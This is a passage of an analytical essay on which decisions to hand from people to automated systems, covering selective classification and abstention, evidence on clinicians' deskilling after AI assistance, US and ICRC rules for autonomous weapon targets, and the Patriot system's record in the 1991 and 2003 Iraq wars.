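In the example, somebody had already sorted the X-rays into clear and ambiguous, but in practice a hospital would probably want the software to do this. Researchers call this selective classification. The system gives each case a confidence score, decides the cases above some threshold, and abstains on the rest. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk as its error rate on those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and usually risk as well. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For the AI in the example, the risk is 0.5 percent at 80 percent coverage and 4.4 percent at full coverage.

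*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every case it would get right above every case it would get wrong. An ideal system with 90 percent accuracy could decide 90 percent of its cases without error. Real systems fall short because some cases are truly ambiguous, the model may be too weak, there may be too little test data, and the model may rank its own answers badly.

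Bad ranking is hard to fix. Engineers often calibrate a model's confidence, so that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent. This makes the scores more accurate, but if they all move up or down together, their order stays the same, and the system keeps the same cases at any given coverage. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the most common calibration method left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order.

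To see what happens on unfamiliar cases, they also rotated and stretched simple artificial data, corrupted ordinary photographs to different degrees, and tested a cancer-detection system on images from a different hospital system. The further the new cases were from the old ones, the further accuracy fell below the ideal curve, until "abstention no longer isolates easy inputs." The models were confident in wrong answers, which is a serious problem for staging because the cases a system decides alone are the ones it is confident about.

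A few such cases would reverse the result in this example. Suppose some of the 800 apparently clear X-rays are unfamiliar to the AI. It is confident about them anyway and gets half of them wrong, while radiologists find them as easy as the others. With nine of these X-rays, staging makes slightly more errors than leaving everything to radiologists. With 20, it makes about 44 errors, compared with 38 for radiologists alone.

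Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a well-known one that uses labeled cases to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a set limit with high probability. The guarantee assumes that future cases will resemble the labeled ones. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) extends the idea to a new population if the relationship between the data and the right answer stays the same and the labeled cases include every kind of case found in that population, though the proportions may differ within limits. Software tested on adults of all ages might get a guarantee for a hospital whose patients are mostly elderly, but not for newborns. If no threshold meets the limit, the procedure gives no guarantee. A system could meet any limit on its errors by referring every case to a person, but *Certify or Refuse* does not count that as a success.

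### Should something else set the order?

Severity is the most obvious alternative to clarity as a basis for deciding what to hand over first. Under the rule, a worse potential mistake doesn't by itself strengthen the case for a human decision, though people often assume it does. As errors become more harmful, the burden of a referral matters less by comparison, so the case should go to whoever is less likely to be wrong. In the imaginary hospital, making every error ten times as harmful would strengthen the argument for letting AI read the clear X-rays.

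Severity matters in other ways, though. Counting errors can hide the fact that some are worse than others. If AI's four errors on the clear X-rays were missed cancers and the radiologists' eight were false alarms, the radiologists would be the better choice. Rabanser and Papernot's ideal curve counts every error as equal, and they acknowledge that it would need extending for decisions like these. Also, nobody knows a new system's true error rate at the start, but an institution can learn it with little harm by beginning with decisions where mistakes are minor. Severity is therefore a good basis for choosing which decisions to hand over first, even when it makes no difference to who should decide in the end. This would make sense of One New Zealand's caution about prices.

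Whether a decision can be reversed matters in a similar way. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a British psychologist's paper about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft, recommends shutting a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. The reading that triggers a shutdown may be quite ambiguous, but a false alarm loses only some production. Reversibility may be a better basis than clarity for choosing which decisions to automate first, because it limits the harm when cases are sorted wrongly. But it limits the harm only if someone discovers the mistake. A hospital can in theory correct a report that wrongly describes an X-ray as normal, but the patient has gone home and nobody has a reason to look again.

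How much time there is to decide can matter more than how ambiguous the case is. A person who has four seconds to judge a radar track may do no better than chance, or may not respond at all. Bainbridge notes that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who has to step in suddenly cannot do. She concludes that for failures that develop within seconds, "reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever the investment needed." If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built. Chow's rule leaves out the option of not building, because it only compares ways of making a decision that a person or machine has to make.

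Radiologists differ in their weaknesses, but a program used in a thousand hospitals has the same weaknesses in all of them. Five neural networks all misdiagnosed the same 823 skin images, which suggests that buying from several suppliers might not help much. However, engineers can correct a program for every hospital at once, which isn't possible with a thousand radiologists. Scale seems to be a reason to start in a few places and expand slowly, but it is much less useful for deciding which cases to start with.

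An institution may also care about who answers for the decision. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by letting it count an AI error as worse than a human one, perhaps because AI errors are harder to find and correct, or because people prefer a human decision. If the imaginary hospital counted each AI error as three human errors, AI's four mistakes on the clear cases would count as twelve, and people should keep deciding those cases. But where AI makes no errors, no extra weight on them would change the result, so Raghu and colleagues think that even institutions with a strong preference for human decisions may find a large share of cases worth automating.

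Some people would reject this way of calculating for certain decisions, such as whether to kill someone or send them to prison. They think a person should make these decisions, however few mistakes a machine makes. One argument is that someone whose life is at stake is owed a decision by a being that can understand what it is taking away. Another is that there must be a person who can be blamed and punished. Since this view depends on the kind of decision rather than its ambiguity, it would rule out letting a machine kill a person even in the clearest case.

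The strongest objection to insisting on human decisions is that more people would be harmed. With the second set of numbers, there would be 58 errors instead of 44, so 14 more people in every thousand would suffer. A defender of human decisions might accept that for imprisonment but not for X-rays. Much also depends on whether the person really decides. If a judge approves whatever the software recommends, the defendant misses out on the lower error rate that a better machine might offer, and doesn't get the human consideration that was supposed to justify giving it up. Bainbridge expects people to remain part of automated systems partly for a political reason: "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component."

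The view is most persuasive for rule ambiguity, where there may be no agreed error rate to put into the formula. A school board arguing over whether a novel depicts a sex act is also deciding what the rule will be. The case for leaving that decision to people rests on who has the authority to make it, and hardly at all on accuracy.

### Leaving people only the hard cases

So far we have assumed that people's error rates stay the same whatever AI does. Bainbridge's famous paper explains why they may not. She writes that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running, after months of less practice than before. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Operators develop their knowledge of how a plant behaves by applying it and seeing the results, so classroom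 teaching is a poor substitute. She also warned that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations were unlikely to have those skills. She argued that once a machine does the simple work, the operator may find the rest harder than before.

Staging by ambiguity deliberately takes the easy parts of the work away from people. In the first version of the example, people start out getting 15 percent of the ambiguous cases wrong. If they lost skill and that rate rose to 17 percent, staging would be no more accurate than leaving every case to them.

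The radiologists might keep their skill, or even improve. They would still read 200 difficult X-rays and have more time for each, whereas most of Bainbridge's operators watched a machine all day and hardly ever took over. But a radiologist may need to see many normal lungs to recognize a slightly abnormal one, and a trainee usually learns on easy cases before moving to hard ones.

A deferral system could make the problem worse. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most work on learning to defer assumes that people's reliability is fixed, although it changes with tiredness and other influences. Their system uses a person's recent results to decide whether to refer a case to them. That should help when a radiologist is tired at the end of a shift. But if her results are slipping because she gets too little practice, the system would send her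 even fewer cases.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence on lost skill in medicine. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, then switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

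Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the tool, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the tool on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which was better than the doctors did without it in the same months but no better than they had done before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials have overstated the benefit of AI because using it may already have affected the doctors in the comparison group. An institution that measures its staff's error rate only after AI has arrived could also overstate the benefit when it applies the decision rule.

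The study has weaknesses. The number of colonoscopies at the centers nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, mostly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centers where they started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change. The AI also didn't decide anything by itself. The study looked at people who get used to help, so it is only indirect evidence about people who lose their easy cases.

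Other doctors disagreed about how to interpret the study. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on a tool for part of a task will practice that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, which is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. Their letter cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to point something out. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

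One such trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before the period with AI and 27.2 percent after, a difference well within chance. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the tool and was 36.3 percent afterward, but after adjustment for differences between patients there was no lasting change in either direction.

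Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the tool had been taken away for good, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests that the decline could fade once doctors have to manage alone again. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to staging, because under staging doctors keep using the AI. The Norwegian trial was also small enough to miss a modest decline. A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years either, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

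With the evidence this thin, the case for a precaution depends largely on its drawbacks, which look small. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work with the AI turned off, and to audit doctors' performance with and without it separately. In the imaginary hospital, giving 80 of the 800 clear X-rays back to the radiologists would add 0.4 errors on average, while letting their error rate on the ambiguous ones rise from 15 to 17 percent would add four. Nobody has yet shown how many easy cases a radiologist needs to stay good at the hard ones.

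## Which targets do the rules let a weapon choose by itself?

Hospitals and companies can largely choose which decisions to hand to machines first. Armies have less freedom because the law of war already limits what they may attack. Under its most basic duty, distinction, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

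Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States never ratified the protocol but uses a similar definition. Even an attack on a military objective is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

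### A tank, a bridge, a bus and a surrendering fighter

A tank is a military objective by nature, meaning that its inherent character is military. A weapon may have trouble detecting a tank through smoke, or may mistake an inflatable copy for a real one, but these are problems of perception, which better sensors can reduce. Once the weapon has correctly identified an enemy tank, its legal status as a military objective is rarely in doubt.

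Almost any machine could recognize a bridge, but it is harder to decide whether the rules allow an attack on it. A bridge is civilian unless, say, an army is moving supplies across it or is about to. Even then, someone has to judge whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage, which may depend on things a drone's camera can't see, such as where the enemy plans to go and whether there is another crossing nearby.

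A bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers, because of its use. When the soldiers get off, the bus becomes civilian again, though it may look the same from above.

The law protects anyone who is surrendering or is too badly wounded or sick to fight, so a fighter can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A weapon aimed at people would therefore have to handle both perceptual ambiguity, such as whether a man is raising his hands or about to throw something, and rule ambiguity, such as whether a villager who carries ammunition to the front is taking a direct part. Both would often arise with the same person.

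The way autonomous weapons work makes these changes harder to deal with. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, explains why in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The user of such a weapon does not pick a particular target. The weapon carries a target profile, such as a shape, heat signature or speed, and strikes whatever matches it. The user probably won't know what will set off a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that a commander has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, for the whole area and time that the weapon is active.

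Suppose a commander sends out a drone at noon to patrol a road for six hours and strike any green bus, because the enemy is moving troops in green buses. At noon, every lawyer on the commander's staff might agree that these buses are military objectives. By four o'clock, the enemy has stopped using them, and one is taking families out of the city. The drone would correctly identify it as a green bus and strike it, killing the families inside.

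The ICRC would therefore limit these weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. This is stricter than requiring only that the classification be clear at the start. The green bus was a clear case at noon because the competent judges agreed, but their agreement didn't settle how to classify it four hours later.

### Who has to approve an American weapon

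Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, contains no list of permitted targets. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," without defining what is appropriate. According to Just Security, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

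The directive does control who must approve a weapon. According to the Department of Defense, an autonomous weapon normally has to pass a senior review twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator for more input.

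Four groups of weapons can skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed craft against time-critical or saturation attacks, if they select only "materiel targets," meaning equipment.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only equipment.
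- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, for example by jamming it.

The second exemption covers guns like Phalanx, which defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. A speedboat heading for a warship counts as equipment even with four people aboard, so the exemption does not distinguish crewed targets from uncrewed ones.

The directive's rule on modified weapons is the part that best addresses worries about trust transfer. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A good record against radars would not be enough to let the same weapon attack trucks. But the rule doesn't cover weapons that use an exemption, because they never had a senior review. The Navy could extend a supervised gun's targets from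 missiles to speedboats under the same exemption, with only the ordinary approval process.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, according to the text reproduced in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Outsiders can't easily check how well the review works, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it.

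### From 2012 to the next revision

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive forbids autonomous weapons that target people. The 2012 version let supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed craft go through the Department of Defense's ordinary approval process, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets." A weapon that selected people fell outside this exemption and needed approval from senior officials. The 2023 version drops the phrase about humans and limits the exemption to weapons that target materiel, which has much the same effect.

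Other changes in 2023 probably matter more. The update added an exemption for defending uncrewed craft and allowed a base's defenses to include weapons located elsewhere. It also removed a sentence from the 2012 text that required designers to make sure a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The effect may be small, because a weapon with an intended autonomous mode still needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. But an army will most want its drones to carry on alone when their communications are jammed. Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change," which is fair as far as targets are concerned.

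The directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also leaves some cases unresolved. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Because the commander selected the formation, the swarm is semi-autonomous. But by the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets, even though the tanks are clearly military by nature.

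The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in early September. As of early December, no revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The presidential memorandum that set the deadline also orders a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Gallego (2026), an Arizona senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a rapid rewrite that might cut back testing or human judgment. In the part of the letter that DefenseScoop quoted, he warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or allied troops, and that host countries would then restrict American access to bases.

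Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programs together. It is due to reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the planners wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

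The plans cover a commander, career paths and purchasing powers. They don't change which targets a weapon may choose, but they could affect how the rules work. Under the directive, the armed services generally develop weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders use them as approved. The new command would have "service-like authorities," so it might both develop weapons and use them, as Special Operations Command already does. Its mission is to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, so it would have reason to consider the review too slow.

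### Where the Red Cross would draw the line

The ICRC wants a treaty that limits targets directly. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to a draft that governments have been discussing. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

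The ICRC supports the second limit with the example of a bus that has carried troops but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. An object that is military by nature is much less likely to have become civilian by then. The ICRC also doubts that weapons that choose human targets by themselves could be used in any realistic combat situation without a significant risk of illegal attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It worries, too, that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of weapons designed to target people.

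In its position paper, the ICRC also wants to limit how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates, to keep it away from places where civilians are present, and to require a human supervisor who can step in and turn it off. It says armies already use most of these weapons in roughly this way, mainly against missiles, radars and warships, where there are no civilians, and nearly always under supervision. Land mines are the main exception. The ICRC counts them as crude autonomous weapons because a victim sets them off, but Directive 3000.09 excludes them.

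The American and ICRC approaches agree about the incoming missile and little else. The table applies each of them to five imaginary cases.

| An autonomous weapon that would select | Under Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Under the ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A missile flying at a crewed warship, with an operator supervising | No senior review | Legal, within the other limits |
| A civilian speedboat full of explosives heading for the same ship, with an operator supervising | Probably no senior review | Illegal, because the boat is military only by use |
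| Enemy tanks, on an offensive mission | Senior review | Legal, within the other limits |
| A bridge that the enemy is using, on an offensive mission | Senior review | Illegal |
| Enemy soldiers, on an offensive mission | Senior review | Illegal |

The American rule is least strict when a weapon is defending against an urgent attack under human supervision, whereas the ICRC's rule depends on the type of target. For example, a speedboat is a more ambiguous target than a tank, but the Pentagon makes it easier to automate attacks on speedboats because the crew of the ship being defended has so little time to respond.

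Neither the ICRC's position paper nor the US directive deals well with software that chooses targets and passes them to a person for approval. The position paper leaves such software out, and the directive classifies only weapon systems. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

### How the limit dropped out of the treaty talks

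Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. Since 2024, a group of experts from member states has worked on a set of elements for rules on these weapons. A growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want regulation or a ban (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

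Versions of the experts' text from May and December 18, 2025 included the restriction to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft report did not. That draft also contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC complained that without these two limits the text was much less effective against the specific risks of autonomous weapons, and asked governments to add both.

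It still called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a binding treaty. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgment and control, and tests in realistic and varied environments. Those provisions restrict how an army uses a weapon, but they do not rule out the bridge or the bus as targets.

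At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, member states asked experts to develop an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Restoring the limit on targets will be difficult because CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

### Is a fixed list of targets a good idea?

One argument against a list is that existing law is already sufficient. The rule of distinction applies to every weapon, as the ICRC itself accepts. It already forbids a commander to launch a drone without being confident that it will strike only military objectives. A list would add nothing in that case, and in others it would forbid lawful attacks. For example, if an armored column is crossing a remote bridge at night with no civilians nearby, a person might legally order a strike on the bridge.

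Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Pentagon policy requires vendors to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use," and that the Pentagon pressured Anthropic when the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

Relying on existing law alone is a problem because it requires a result without saying how to achieve it. Two commanders could launch the same bus-hunting drone, both believing in good faith that they had assessed every possible strike, and only one might be right. Engineers also need to know what to build before any particular attack. They can design for a "no buses" rule and inspectors can test it, but a duty to account for all foreseeable changes in how a bus is used is much harder to turn into software. A list rules out some lawful strikes but gives people a rule they can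 follow and check, which seems a reasonable trade if those strikes are few or a person can still order them.

A rule that lets weapons choose only targets that are military by nature looks worse when the target is a hobby drone. A cheap quadcopter carrying a grenade toward a trench is arguably military only by its use, and the soldiers in the trench may have seconds to react. If a treaty stopped a defensive gun from choosing that target, armies would probably ignore the treaty. Negotiators could count any armed drone as a weapon, which would make it military by nature, but then the gun would have to detect the grenade to tell an armed drone from an unarmed one.

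Critics can also point out that tanks are not always clear cases. The crew may be climbing out to surrender. The tank may be a war memorial, or the army's own side may have recently captured it. An object can be military by nature and still be friendly, like the British and American jets that Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An enemy who knows that a weapon attacks only tanks could also put decoys beside an apartment block to draw its fire there.

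The ICRC claims only that objects that are military by nature carry a significantly lower risk, so its limits on time, area and the presence of civilians have to deal with most of the remaining risk. A tank-hunting drone might find a memorial if it searches a city for a day, but is unlikely to find one in ten minutes over an empty stretch of desert. If negotiators restored the list but left out those other limits, they would remove much of the ambiguity in the rules but hardly any of the danger from decoys.

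Another worry is that opponents may not comply with the limits. An army whose weapons need a person's approval to hit a bridge could lose to one whose weapons don't, especially where jamming cuts the link to that person. Supporters of limits can answer that the army could still attack the bridge under human direction, so it would be at a disadvantage only when nobody can communicate with the weapon in time, although such cases may become common.

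Past weapons bans offer some support to both sides. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before such weapons were widely used, and the ban on anti-personnel land mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the land mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia.

A list could also become outdated. The ICRC argues for stable targets on the assumption that a weapon works from a fairly crude profile, like "green bus." A drone with a good vision model might check again just before the strike, detect children at the windows and turn away. If it did this more reliably than a pilot would, forbidding it to attack buses could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC replies that people, who remain accountable, have to determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that to a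 machine. It also argues that using a weapon whose output the user can't predict, understand or explain amounts to firing blind.

The second reply raises a difficulty for the designers of such a drone. The more the drone judges for itself whether a bus is still a military objective, the harder it is for the commander to know at noon what the drone will do at four.

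## How have automated weapons done on clear and on ambiguous targets?

Both the American and ICRC rules allow a weapon to choose an incoming missile as its target by itself. The US Army's Patriot air-defense system did this in two wars against Iraq, and in the second it also shot down two friendly jets. Its record is unusually well documented, though the Army still keeps many details secret.

The Patriot air-defense missile system needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to mistake for a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where fighters and airliners also fly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, took part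 in early studies that found the automatic mode too "brittle" for ordinary air defense, meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the response, so crews facing them had to use it.

### What did Patriot hit in 1991?

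During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 80 modified Scuds, a crude type of ballistic missile, at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot engaged most of them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992), President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory that made Patriot that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds.

Claims about the Patriot missile's effectiveness soon shrank. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a review for Congress, gives the Army's December 1991 estimate. The House Government Operations Committee's *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* gives the estimate that replaced it four months later. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the lowest figure.

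| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| December 1991 | Army | Success against over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | Success against 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, with high confidence of a destroyed warhead in 25% of cases |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |

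These numbers don't all measure the same thing, because the Army also counted Scuds that Patriot had hit or diverted without destroying the warhead. GAO's strong evidence included wreckage with Patriot fragments in it. In another 16 percent of engagements the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Together with the 9 percent that had strong evidence, these make up the 25 percent of engagements in which the Army was most sure of a kill. The auditors therefore found strong evidence for little more than a third of those kills.

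GAO concluded that nobody could work out Patriot's true success rate, because the Army hadn't collected the data, so the 9 percent figure should not be read as that rate. Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organization MITRE, told the House committee that a Scud warhead would have demolished almost any house it hit, so the lack of such devastation suggested that something was stopping the warheads. The committee replied, in effect, that many of the Scuds had come down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also turned out to be duds. An Israeli analyst testified that his country's officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more.

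The early claims were so high partly because Patriot's own record of its kills was unreliable. The 1991 version exploded near its target instead of striking it. The system recorded a "probable kill" if the missile went off close to where the computer had calculated that the Scud should be, even when the fuse went off at six times the distance needed for a likely kill. People on the ground saw an explosion in the sky and drew the same conclusion. Several times, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. An army that wants to give a weapon more autonomy because of its good record needs some other way to find out what the weapon hit.

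How clear these cases were is also debatable. A Scud is easy to tell from an airliner, but Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up as they descended, so Patriot had to distinguish the warhead from the debris. The committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war were used against debris or false targets.

On another occasion, Patriot failed even though the target was clear. A separate GAO audit, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), found that a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and that a software error made its tracking less accurate the longer it ran. The battery failed to track and intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) writes that specialists knew about the error and had developed a fix, but hadn't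 treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

The Army was nevertheless very pleased with Patriot after the war. Hawley thinks this self-congratulation led to complacency, and then to "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on, the system's automatic operating mode." There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automated command and control and urged the Army to be careful with the automatic mode, but he "got nowhere." The Army later cut its crews' training and experience.

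### The British Tornado

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had better interceptors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. This time the good record was real, though the missiles were easier targets in some respects, because they were fairly slow and didn't break up like the Scuds of 1991.

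In the early hours of March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the jet began to descend, it came within range of a Patriot battery whose crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.

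The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft is supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the airmen didn't know about. All coalition aircraft were also using a simpler, unencrypted version of IFF, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to talk to headquarters through another battery's radio and had a poor picture of who else was flying nearby.

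The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. The British board of inquiry thought that if they had waited, the jet's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." They had practiced recognizing generic threats but hadn't concentrated on spotting false alarms. The board accepted that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but thought those rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft in this situation.

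A descending object that doesn't answer IFF could be a missile or a jet with a broken transponder, so the target was perceptually ambiguous. The crew saw very little of that ambiguity because the computer had turned the information into a single symbol with a definite meaning before it reached them.

### The US Navy F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but no one was killed.

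Commanders had wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They could have taken the batteries out of automatic mode, but then the crews might have been too slow to stop a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, they left automatic mode on and had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone made them ready.

On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks."

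For *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, relied mostly on unnamed Army sources. They told him that the symbol the crew saw looked highly credible and unlike any of the earlier false tracks. Several batteries seemed to be tracking the apparent missile, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted point of impact on the battery. The crew had seconds to act. They could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

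According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's defense only wanted to prepare the launchers when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. He either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile near the end of its flight and found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

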